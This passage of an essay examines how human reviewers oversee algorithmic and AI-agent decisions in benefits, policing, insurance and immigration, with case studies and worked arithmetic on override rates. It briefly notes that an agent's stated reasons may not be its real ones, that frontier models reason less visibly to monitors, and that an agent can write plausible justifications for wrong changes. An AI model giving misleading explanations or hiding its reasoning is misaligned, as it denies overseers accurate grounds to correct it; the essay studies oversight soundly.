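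Hotline workers may fear missing a child in danger more than troubling a family without cause, which would explain the difference. Staff in a benefits office might have the opposite priority if their managers worry mostly about overpayments. They would then be quicker to question an award that is too high than to question the warehouse worker's €300.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success mainly to their access to other information. The workers had heard the call, and they could still look up the county's original records, which contained the correct information. They also had time to do so and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they were studying past decisions. They also ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

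That question is more pressing when agents prepare whole decisions. A caseworker who has never worked out a tenant's usual income will have little sense of when a figure looks odd, and that skill takes a long time to learn. In their work on unemployment insurance, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

The Allegheny workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. A worker who judges a family mainly by the call may reach the right decision without realising that the score is wrong. The fault then goes unrepaired and can affect the next family. The same could happen in the housing office if experienced caseworkers quietly fixed odd awards and never told the system owners.

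Cheng and colleagues later studied four years of decisions at the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

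### Drafted questions in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, by Magesh and colleagues, reports a trial at Colorado's labour department in which a language model wrote text for officials, whereas the hotline tool produced only a number. When someone who has left a job claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator compares the claimant's account with the employer's and often sends follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. The adjudicator can choose topics, give instructions and edit the drafts.

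Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims and switched each week between using the tool and working alone. They produced 788 sets of questions, counting cases where they decided to ask none. Senior managers and members of the department's quality assurance team then compared the sets in pairs, without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them.

The adjudicators left the tool's draft unchanged in 22% of cases and discarded it almost completely in 1%. They edited it in the rest, and the reviewers clearly preferred the drafts the adjudicators had worked on to the tool's own. Magesh and colleagues conclude that neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion played much role. Editing also took time, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds per case, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions written with the tool's help were no better overall than those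 the adjudicators wrote alone.

These results are encouraging because the adjudicators plainly read what the tool had written. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial shows how much people edit, not how many mistakes they notice. An adjudicator can improve the wording of three questions and still overlook that a fourth is missing. Half of the adjudicators reported that the tool often or sometimes pointed them to topics they might have missed, so even experienced people overlook things, and they might not notice a topic that the tool had left out.

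The conditions were also unusually good. The cases were old, and the adjudicators had no backlog to clear. Even without AI, they wrote better questions in the trial than the department had originally sent. The reviewers preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. Magesh and colleagues think the participants may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. The tool also displayed the claimant's and the employer's statements above its draft, so the adjudicator could check each question against them. The adjudicator would still have had to read the answers and decide the claim.

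### Why a finished file may be harder to check than a score

The housing agent does more of the work than either of these tools, and the caseworker sees the evidence that the agent chose.

A hotline worker in Allegheny had to form a view of the family because a score of 14 did not determine what to do. The score and the worker's impression came from partly different sources, so a disagreement between them could reveal a problem. In the housing office, the summary, the calculation and the letter all come from the agent's reading of a single income record. They share the same mistake, so a caseworker who compares the letter with the summary will find that they match.

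De-Arteaga and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. The Allegheny tool did not display the facts behind its score. The researchers think that displaying them might have helped workers detect the fault, but that workers might also have trusted this summary and stopped opening the original records. Workers would then have missed more of the cases that the tool had underestimated. An agent's file is a much fuller summary and includes well-written reasons.

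Suppose, for illustration, that a caseworker recognises the overdue wages in 80% of such files after opening the payslips, but in only 5% after reading just the summary. The caseworker would then detect 80% of the errors by always opening the payslips, but only 27.5% by opening them in three files out of ten (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%). The caseworker is equally competent in both situations, but in the second a good summary makes opening the payslips seem unnecessary. Opening them every time would also use up much of the time that the agent was meant to save.

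The type of task may add to the risk. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that a person could in principle know, and algorithm aversion in forecasts, which nobody can get right every time. An eligibility decision is more like a diagnosis, because someone can establish a tenant's usual income. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, and staff in a benefits office handle many complex tasks under a lot of time pressure.

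Asking the agent to explain itself only partly helps. The explanations in the Dutch police experiment did not significantly change officers' trust, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even a complete log may not contain the step a reviewer needs.

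However, reviewers can do serious harm when they receive no reasons for a system's choices. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to score applications for childcare benefits for the risk of errors and fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the system's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. A civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no information about why the system had selected them. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, sometimes over a mistake as small as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

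Officials who do not know that nationality raised a score cannot object to it. The Dutch officials had only an application flagged as suspicious, and someone who searches a long file for a fault will often find one. Under strict repayment rules, even a trivial fault could seem to confirm the suspicion. The hotline workers in Allegheny did not know the reasons for their scores either, but they still corrected many of them. They could judge a family by the call and by records they knew well, whereas the Dutch officials began with a suspicion. An explanation would have helped the Dutch officials see the discrimination, but they also needed permission to conclude that nothing serious was wrong.

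### When following the agent is the better choice

All this assumes that noticing more errors leads to better decisions. A reviewer who doubts a result may be wrong, though, and the more accurate the agent is, the more often that happens. Suppose a reviewer doubts 60% of the agent's wrong results and 4% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Agent is right in 95% of cases | Agent is right in 99% of cases |
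|---|---|---|
| Wrong results that the reviewer doubts | 30 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| Right results that the reviewer doubts | 38 of 950 | About 40 of 990 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 44% | 13% |

A reviewer who overrides every result they doubt makes things worse with either agent, even if every override of a wrong result corrects it. If the agent's error rate is *p*, and the reviewer doubts a share *d* of wrong results and a share *f* of right ones, overriding on doubt helps only when *d* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*). With *d* at 60%, *f* has to stay below about 3.2% for the first agent and 0.6% for the second. Few people reviewing hundreds of files a week could be that precise.

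Studies of real overrides support this objection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm would have when they overrode its recommendation on whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

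Officials who work without AI make many mistakes too. Magesh and colleagues cite federal figures showing that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect, although the federal measure also covers procedural errors. If an agent reduced that share to 10%, claimants would be far better off, even if nobody caught the remaining errors.

So deference is often reasonable, and an agency should not treat every approval as a sign of laziness. But an agency has duties besides accuracy. Professionals who always followed the generic system would have earned more by discriminating against women. An agency that refuses benefits to people because of their nationality breaks the law even if its predictions are accurate.

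Average accuracy is also a poor guide to faults that the system cannot detect. The Allegheny tool could not detect that a zero in its data was false. A fault like that can affect hundreds of families at once, and someone has to compare the result with information from elsewhere to find it. The housing agent may be right in 99% of cases overall and wrong about nearly every tenant who received overdue wages.

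The studies' results seem to differ largely because of what the reviewers knew. The professionals in the European experiment saw the same few facts about each applicant as the generic model, so they had little to add except their own preferences, whereas the hotline workers had heard the call. Of the judges, 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Colorado's adjudicators, who could read the original statements and knew the work well, improved the drafts they edited.

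A housing office could take account of both sides by treating a doubt as a reason to look further. The caseworker who thinks €300 is low would open three months of payslips before changing anything, which would settle most of the 68 doubtful cases in the first column correctly. This takes a few minutes for each doubtful file, but it would not catch the 20 wrong results that never looked doubtful. To find those, someone has to open the payslips in files that seem correct.

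## Whether reviewers who disagree can act on it

The caseworker in the housing office has opened three months of payslips and now knows that the warehouse worker should receive €480. The veto works only if the caseworker changes the award and the change lasts. A correction can fail if the payment system restores the old figure overnight. Reviewers may also never make the correction, because approving takes one click, while changing a result can mean writing a reason, ringing an employer or finding a supervisor.

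Suppose a manager expects 70 files in a seven-hour day, or one every 6 minutes. As in the agency with 100,000 decisions a month, 16% of the files contain an error and the reviewer notices half of them, or 8% of all files. If each correction takes another 20 minutes, a reviewer who corrects every error they notice finishes about 55 files. A colleague who notices the same errors but approves the files anyway finishes all 70 and has better monthly figures.

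*How Context Matters* (2025), a study of Polish job centres, argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their working conditions. The best-documented cases involve older rule-based or statistical systems, not AI agents. But the pressures on reviewers come more from their jobs than from the software, so findings about those pressures should apply to agents better than findings about how people interpret a score.

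### Four-minute interviews in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance". A counsellor interviewed the person and chose preset answers to 16 questions, and the program took eight more answers from the register. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a total above 22 put someone in the second profile and a total above 59 in the third. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes.

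The program only made a recommendation, and the counsellor could change the profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from early ministry figures that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. With an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, that is one or two changes per caseload. Later figures stayed below 4%. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so many of them knew it existed.

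The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took 4 minutes or less, which left counsellors at most 15 seconds per question. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. At that speed, many counsellors probably had no opinion of their own to set against the program's result. Those who did disagree needed extra time to change the result, and they had little to spare.

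The 0.58% counts only open disagreement. Counsellors could also change the outcome by adjusting the answers they entered, and the log would show an ordinary approval. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. One strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. In HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), Niklas describes clerks who treated the computer as the final authority, others who used it as part of a broader assessment, and others who fitted the profile to what the person wanted.

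In 2016 the ministry asked job centres what they thought of profiling. According to the government's memorandum to the repeal bill, published by the Sejm (the lower house of parliament), 44.6% of 327 job centres answered that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 21.4% found it hard to say. 80.1% wanted the rules changed. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* words the first result more strongly, reporting that 44% found profiling useless in their daily work.

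These answers make it hard to treat the low override rate as a sign of a good system, but they don't prove that counsellors approved profiles they thought were wrong. A counsellor could consider the scheme pointless and still agree that, by its criteria, a person belonged in the third profile. More than half of the job centres (54.1%) objected that the scheme was too inflexible because each profile allowed only a fixed list of measures. Changing the profile did not let a counsellor combine measures from two lists.

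The counsellor's unused option mattered more because unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profile. Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, found only one rule on changing a profile later, and it applied when the person's situation had changed. Someone whose profile had been wrong from the start therefore depended on the counsellor to correct it.

### Reasons for saying no, but not for saying yes

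A Polish counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it registered all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. A counsellor who accepted the profile did not have to explain anything. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska regard this as one reason for the low rate of changes. The official manual did encourage one kind of change, for people whose attitude did not seem to match their answers, so counsellors could easily see the option as a defence against cheating instead of a way to help someone the program had misjudged.

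The United Kingdom's Home Office has a similar arrangement for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which cases immigration enforcement officials should work on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the training manuals through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes, while those who accept it click a button and confirm that other records are up to date. The Home Office declined to tell the newspaper whether this biased officials towards accepting. It describes the tool as rule-based and says that a person remains responsible for each decision.

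Requiring a reason for overrides discourages careless or prejudiced ones and can show the system owners where the tool goes wrong. But if only disagreement requires a reason, reviewers have to spend extra time whenever they disagree. Suppose the explanation takes 5 minutes. An official who has a mild doubt about ten cases a day would need 50 minutes to explain them all. The official will probably write up the clearest two or three and accept the rest, so the system owners hear only about the obvious faults.

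### Staff whose target was the prediction

Polish counsellors also had a financial reason not to fight for people in the third profile. Job centres with good placement results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, writes that poorly paid staff often saw the bonus as a fourteenth month's salary. It drew their attention towards people who would find work easily. The Polish target rewarded placements, but former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, describe a target that rewarded agreement with the computer itself.

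NaviHealth managed the care of older patients who needed a nursing home or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its program nH Predict compared each patient with past patients and estimated how many days of care the patient would need. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or fired.

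If such a target applies to a whole caseload, a case manager with 20 patients, each predicted to need 17 days, has a total of 340 days. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days, and a 1% margin allows about three. One patient who recovers slowly and needs four more days uses up the entire 1% margin. After that, the case manager can give a second slow patient more time only by missing the target or sending someone else home early.

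A target like this also makes length of stay a poor test of the program's accuracy. When staff end care close to the predicted day, actual stays match the prediction, so the program looks accurate even if patients needed more care. Finding out whether they did requires a measure the target does not control, such as how many patients returned to hospital.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says that it uses nH Predict as a guide to help inform families and care providers, not to make coverage decisions, and that doctors base refusals on the criteria of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

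### Three hundred thousand refusals in a hundred hours

Doctors at the insurer Cigna may have refused claims without looking at the cases. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on a list that the company considered justified for the diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023 that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them that doctors could submit 50 refusals at a time without opening the patients' files.

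Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at 6 minutes each, or the work of about 107 full-time reviewers over the two months. To ask its doctors to "look more closely," Cigna would have had to hire many more of them or refuse far fewer claims.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI. Cigna uses it for certain routine, low-cost procedures, mostly to pay claims faster. It does so only after treatment, so no one goes without care, but patients may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna to continue, again without deciding whether the doctors' review was adequate.

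The speed may have been adequate for the simplest refusals, since a missing diagnosis code does not take 6 minutes to spot. But doctors who signed 50 refusals with one click had no chance to form an opinion on each one, so nobody had to suppress their disagreement.

### A supervisor's consent

Some agencies let reviewers act on a disagreement only if a supervisor consents, as the Dutch food inspectorate did with INSPECT and Allegheny County with its mandatory label. The last share in the earlier formula, *a*, is then the share of noticed errors that reviewers ask to correct, multiplied by the share of those requests that supervisors approve. If reviewers ask to correct 75% of these errors and supervisors approve 80% of the requests, reviewers can correct 60% of the errors they notice.

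The two percentages also affect each other. Reviewers who expect a busy supervisor to turn them down will make requests only in the clearest cases. The supervisor then approves nearly every request, and someone reading the records may conclude that the supervisor is generous and that reviewers seldom disagree. To detect this effect, an agency has to ask reviewers about the requests they decided not to make.

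Requiring a supervisor's consent does not necessarily stop workers from overriding the system. In Allegheny, workers and supervisors still closed about a third of the mandatory cases without an investigation. The requirement may even have helped, since a worker whose supervisor agrees shares responsibility for the decision. This matters especially where a mistake could endanger a child and lead to someone losing their job.

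### Blame, and the Spanish police

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions in a program called VioGén, which returns a risk level. The level largely determines how the police protect her, from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger, as AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains.

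Officials told the New York Times that police keep VioGén's result about 95% of the time, according to an investigation that The Star republished in 2024. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) dates the figure to a 2014 study, and Eticas (2024), an outside auditor of VioGén, attributes it to work by Zurita Bayona from that year. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) still uses the figure, citing the audit. It therefore describes how officers behaved in the program's first seven years, and the ministry has revised the questionnaire since then. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers on how officers use the tool today.

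A risk level that is too low can have fatal consequences. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. Judicial reports give the risk level for 98 of them, and in 55 cases it was negligible or low. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but the risk levels of the other 149 women are not public.) Lobna Hemid's husband killed her near Madrid in 2022, seven weeks after the police had accepted a low-risk score for her.

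The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases. The score does seem informative. In 2024, 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If the score were worthless, one would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have been at those levels, but 55 were. The comparison is rough because the shares have changed over the years.

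The deaths prove that some scores were wrong, but they do not show that an officer saw the danger and kept quiet. In Hemid's case the police apparently missed information, since neighbours and staff at her children's school told the newspaper that nobody had interviewed them. The earlier premise, that the reviewer notices the error, did not hold in her case.

Still, officers who notice that a risk level looks too low have reasons to hesitate to raise it. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), each level brings protective measures that the police have to carry out. Raising a level creates work for colleagues, and in some places one officer already looks after more than 100 women. But one level can change how soon a follow-up happens. Lina, a woman in Benalmádena, was at medium risk in January 2025, which meant a follow-up within 30 days instead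 of within a week, as at high risk. She died in a fire three weeks after her report, and police arrested her former partner.

Fear of blame adds to the hesitation. If something goes wrong, an officer who followed the score can point to it, while one who departed from it has only personal judgment as a defense. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision they had changed.

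Following the system does not reliably protect the reviewer, however. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the New York Times that people credit the system for a success but blame a failure on the human who should have monitored it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

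One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on what they could see and made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them instead of on the panel's designers.

The housing office could treat its caseworker the same way. The agent chose one month's income, the system owner wrote the vague instruction, and the manager set the 6 minutes, but the caseworker's name is on the letter. If a newspaper takes up the case, the office can truthfully say that a trained official approved the award. The office also has less reason to repair anything, since it can retrain or discipline the caseworker and leave the agent as it is.

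Organisations are sometimes held liable, though. Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for protection in 2016, and the judge refused, citing VioGén's score of negligible risk among other reasons. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the Spanish state for failing to assess the danger properly.

The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It has four risk levels and can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. Officers must enter more information, and some women receive a personal protection plan, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports. Sanz Gallardo believes these changes give officers back some room for judgment. That may be true of the personal plans. The added information should make the score more accurate, and removing the lowest level means officers no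 longer have to override it. But neither change gives officers more time, more colleagues or more protection from blame when they raise a level. A new count of how often officers raise a level would show whether the redesign has affected them.

### Where people override all the time

Doctors reject computer advice far more often than Polish clerks or Spanish police did. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Overriding an alert usually takes a click or two, while heeding it often takes longer because the doctor has to find another drug. The doctor also knows the patient, has unquestioned authority to prescribe, and has seen many alerts that did not matter.

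The same holds, to a lesser degree, for people who work with language models. Users reject Claude Code's plans 39% of the time, which takes a sentence or two and discards no finished work. Colorado's adjudicators edited most of their drafts, and they had no backlog to clear.

In these examples disagreeing takes little effort, and no manager counts it against the reviewer. The overrides may still be wrong. Doctors who see dozens of pointless warnings may dismiss the one that matters, so a hospital with a 90% override rate could have bad alerts, careless doctors or both. But these examples show that people don't naturally obey software. When professionals almost never disagree with a system, it makes sense to look at how much effort disagreeing takes and whether they would be penalized for it.

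### Telling suppression from agreement

A low override rate can mean that the system is good, that reviewers defer to a bad system, or that reviewers disagree but keep quiet. To tell these apart, an agency can ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the system's, and then let them make the final decision as usual.

Suppose the housing office does this with 100 files in which it knows the agent was wrong, and makes sure that no wrong decision goes out. In 40 files, the caseworkers' first answer contains the same error, so their silence isn't suppression. In the other 60, their first answer is right, but they change only 20 of the awards. That leaves 40 errors they could have corrected. The agent's reasons may have convinced some caseworkers, so the office should also ask them anonymously whether they still thought the agent was wrong. If they did in 25 of the 40 files they could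 have corrected, the office can count those 25 as suppression.

None of the organisations discussed here has published such a test. Other records would help to settle each case:

| | What is known | Most plausible reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Counsellors openly changed 0.58% of profiles | Haste and suppression, with some hidden changes | Repeat interviews without time pressure, and a check for unusually many scores just above 59 |
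| VioGén | Officers kept 95% of scores in a 2014 study | Unclear | Officers' own estimates before they see the score, compared with later attacks |
| Home Office IPIC | Only a rejection needs a written reason | Some suppression of mild doubts | Rejection rates in offices with and without the duty to explain |
| naviHealth | Staff describe a target of 3%, then 1% | Suppression, if their account is right | Length of stay and returns to hospital before and after the target tightened |
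| Cigna | Refusals took 1.2 seconds on average | The doctors formed no opinion | A second doctor's full reading of a random sample |

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to decide first can also improve their decisions. In two experiments published in 2024 as *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice harmed their decisions more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, though people liked the most effective designs least. A housing office might ask reviewers to decide first on a random share of files, since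 working out every award twice would use up most of the time the agent saves.

Accountability can also help, depending on what people have to answer for. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others. This supports making reviewers answer for their approvals, whether right or wrong, rather than requiring them to explain only their overrides.

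In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported that participants followed an AI's wrong predictions less often when they had more time per decision. The tasks took seconds, however, and the participants had no employer to fear. The experiments on deciding first and on accountability share this weakness, because they tested whether people notice and correct errors in a laboratory, where doing so could not hurt their careers.

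### Remedies that remain proposals

Agencies could require reviewers to explain approvals as fully as they explain changes. If every approval needed a minute of writing, a reviewer with 70 files a day would spend 70 minutes on it and would soon copy and paste much of the text. Agencies could save time by requiring a reason for only one approval in twenty, chosen at random after the reviewer clicks to approve. The same reviewer would then have to explain three or four approvals a day and could not predict which.

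Protected review time means a correction no longer counts against the person who makes it. In the office with 70 files a day, an ordinary file takes 6 minutes and a corrected one 26, so the manager could count each correction as 4.3 files. The careful reviewer who finishes 55 files, including four or five corrections, would then also reach 70. The credit must stay close to the real time, because if it is too high, reviewers gain by changing awards that were right.

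Poland in effect went further when it abolished profiling in June 2019. According to Flaszyńska, job centres kept the questionnaire only as an optional aid. Counsellors no longer had to produce a score, and without one they had no departure to justify. Any unemployed person could again receive any form of help the law provided. The change also brought back the wide discretion that profiling was supposed to reduce.

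Confidential reporting in aviation is a model for reducing the fear of blame. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A benefits agency could give caseworkers the same protections when they report that they approved an award despite doubts, and explain why. The effect of such a scheme on reviewers of AI decisions is unknown.

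AI agents could do some of the extra work of disagreeing, which older systems left to the reviewer. In the housing office, the caseworker could tell the agent to use the worker's usual pay and leave out the overdue wages, and the agent could recalculate the award, rewrite the letter and record the change. If this cut the time for a correction from 20 minutes to 3, the careful reviewer would finish about 67 files a day instead of 55. The caseworker should still write the reason personally, because an agent can produce a plausible justification for any change, including a wrong one.

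## Who can change the rules or stop the system

When the caseworker corrects the warehouse worker's award, that tenant gets the right amount, but the agent still treats the latest income record as usual income. It will therefore underpay the next tenant whose employer pays overdue wages. To prevent that, someone has to change how the agent handles all such applications, or switch it off.

Suppose this one habit causes 1,000 of the 4,000 monthly errors at the agency that makes 100,000 decisions a month. If reviewers correct 15% of these, the same share as for errors overall, they help 150 people a month. A system owner who rewrites one sentence of the instructions might help most of the 1,000, including people whose files no reviewer opens. But system owners can also use this power against reviewers, by changing what the agent proposes and which cases people see, without removing anyone's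 formal right to disagree.

### Five levers

The table shows one common way of dividing control over an agent, though agencies differ:

| Lever | What it could change for the warehouse worker | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the agent looks at one month's income or several | Policy staff choose the wording, and the IT unit enters it |
| Thresholds | Whether the file reaches a caseworker | Managers and policy staff, within the staff budget |
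| Tool permissions | Whether the agent can read payslips or send letters by itself | The IT unit, often with the data-protection officer's consent |
| Choice of model | How the agent interprets a vague phrase | The agency picks a model, but the vendor decides which versions exist |
| Off switch | Whether the agent handles applications at all | The IT unit can operate it, but the head of the agency or the minister usually decides |

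A minister rarely sees the settings but can order the people who control them to make a change. The vendor can change the agent's behaviour by updating the model, without an order from anyone in government.

The EU's AI Act similarly divides duties among the companies that make general-purpose models, the companies that build systems with them and the organisations that use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the gaps in what each group knows. In the housing office, the vendor knows what changed in the latest model but has never read the housing rules, while the policy staff know the rules but not how the new model will interpret "usual income". Each group could make its own changes competently and still cause an error that none of them expected.

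### The tool that stopped recommending release

The best-documented use of these powers to limit case-by-case judgment comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it has to decide whether to detain that person while the case proceeds. The law requires detention for some people. ICE may release others, with or without a bond, which is money they lose if they fail to appear.

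Since 2012 ICE has used a scoring program, the Risk Classification Assessment, to advise on whether to detain or release someone. Evans and Koulish published its scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after years of information requests and a lawsuit. The program, which is not an AI agent, adds up points for danger to the public and the risk of fleeing. It originally recommended release, detention or a decision by a supervisor. An officer records whether they agree, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who departs from the recommendation must write down why.

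Officers overrode nearly 22% of the decisions made by ICE's risk assessment software in its first year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. After ICE changed the scoring in 2014, the rate fell to 7.6%.

One of the 2014 changes, made in January, lowered the highest score for danger to the public that ICE counted as low risk from 4 to 3. Two recent traffic offences gave a person 4 points, so someone with that record became a medium risk, and the program no longer recommended release. A supervisor who wanted to detain that person no longer had to override the program or explain the decision. ICE headquarters told field offices that it wanted to bring the scores closer to the decisions they were already making, and that it expected fewer overrides as a result. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had relied on evidence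 that people it had rated low-risk and released had committed new crimes.

Some of the 2014 changes were lenient. ICE reduced the points for burglary and petty theft, for example, and the program recommended release for more people with community ties and no criminal record. But the override rate fell mainly because the program's recommendations had moved closer to what supervisors already tended to decide, so the lower rate does not show that the advice had become more accurate.

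In February 2015 ICE rewrote the scores again to match the Obama administration's deportation priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and 9 were enough for the highest category. The program also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

The largest change came on 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the program's option to recommend release. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it wanted to align the program with an executive order by President Trump. ICE also cut by two thirds the share of cases that the program referred to a supervisor. After these changes, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

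Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after that date. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The new software is the most plausible cause, because the people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed so much within days. But ICE e-mailed its field offices about the change on 6 June, so some officers may have reacted to the message as well as to the recommendations. Hausman also could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of new flight-risk scores.

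Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the program's recommendations to release someone but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

After a single change at headquarters, about 50 people in every 1,000 decisions stayed in detention who would previously have been released. To restore the old rate case by case, officers would have had to reject 50 more recommendations per 1,000 and get a supervisor's agreement each time. They still had the formal power to override recommendations, but the change at headquarters had a larger effect than all their later overrides combined.

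### What a court could change in New York

In February 2020 a detainee sued ICE's New York office over an alleged policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied that the policy existed. On 31 March Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office not to apply stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

The office kept the altered program. In November 2020 an ICE manager testified that staff still considered its recommendations and that the only change was a new worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons. Nobody was assigned to review the worksheets. The testimony appears in a brief by the detainees' lawyers, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020).

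The two sides settled in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the office to consider each person individually. The office also had to remind officers that the program "is not the final decisionmaker" and that they could always release someone in these cases, even though the program could not recommend it. But the settlement left ICE free to change the program as it wished.

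Newsday reported the office's figures in August 2025:

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Less than 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

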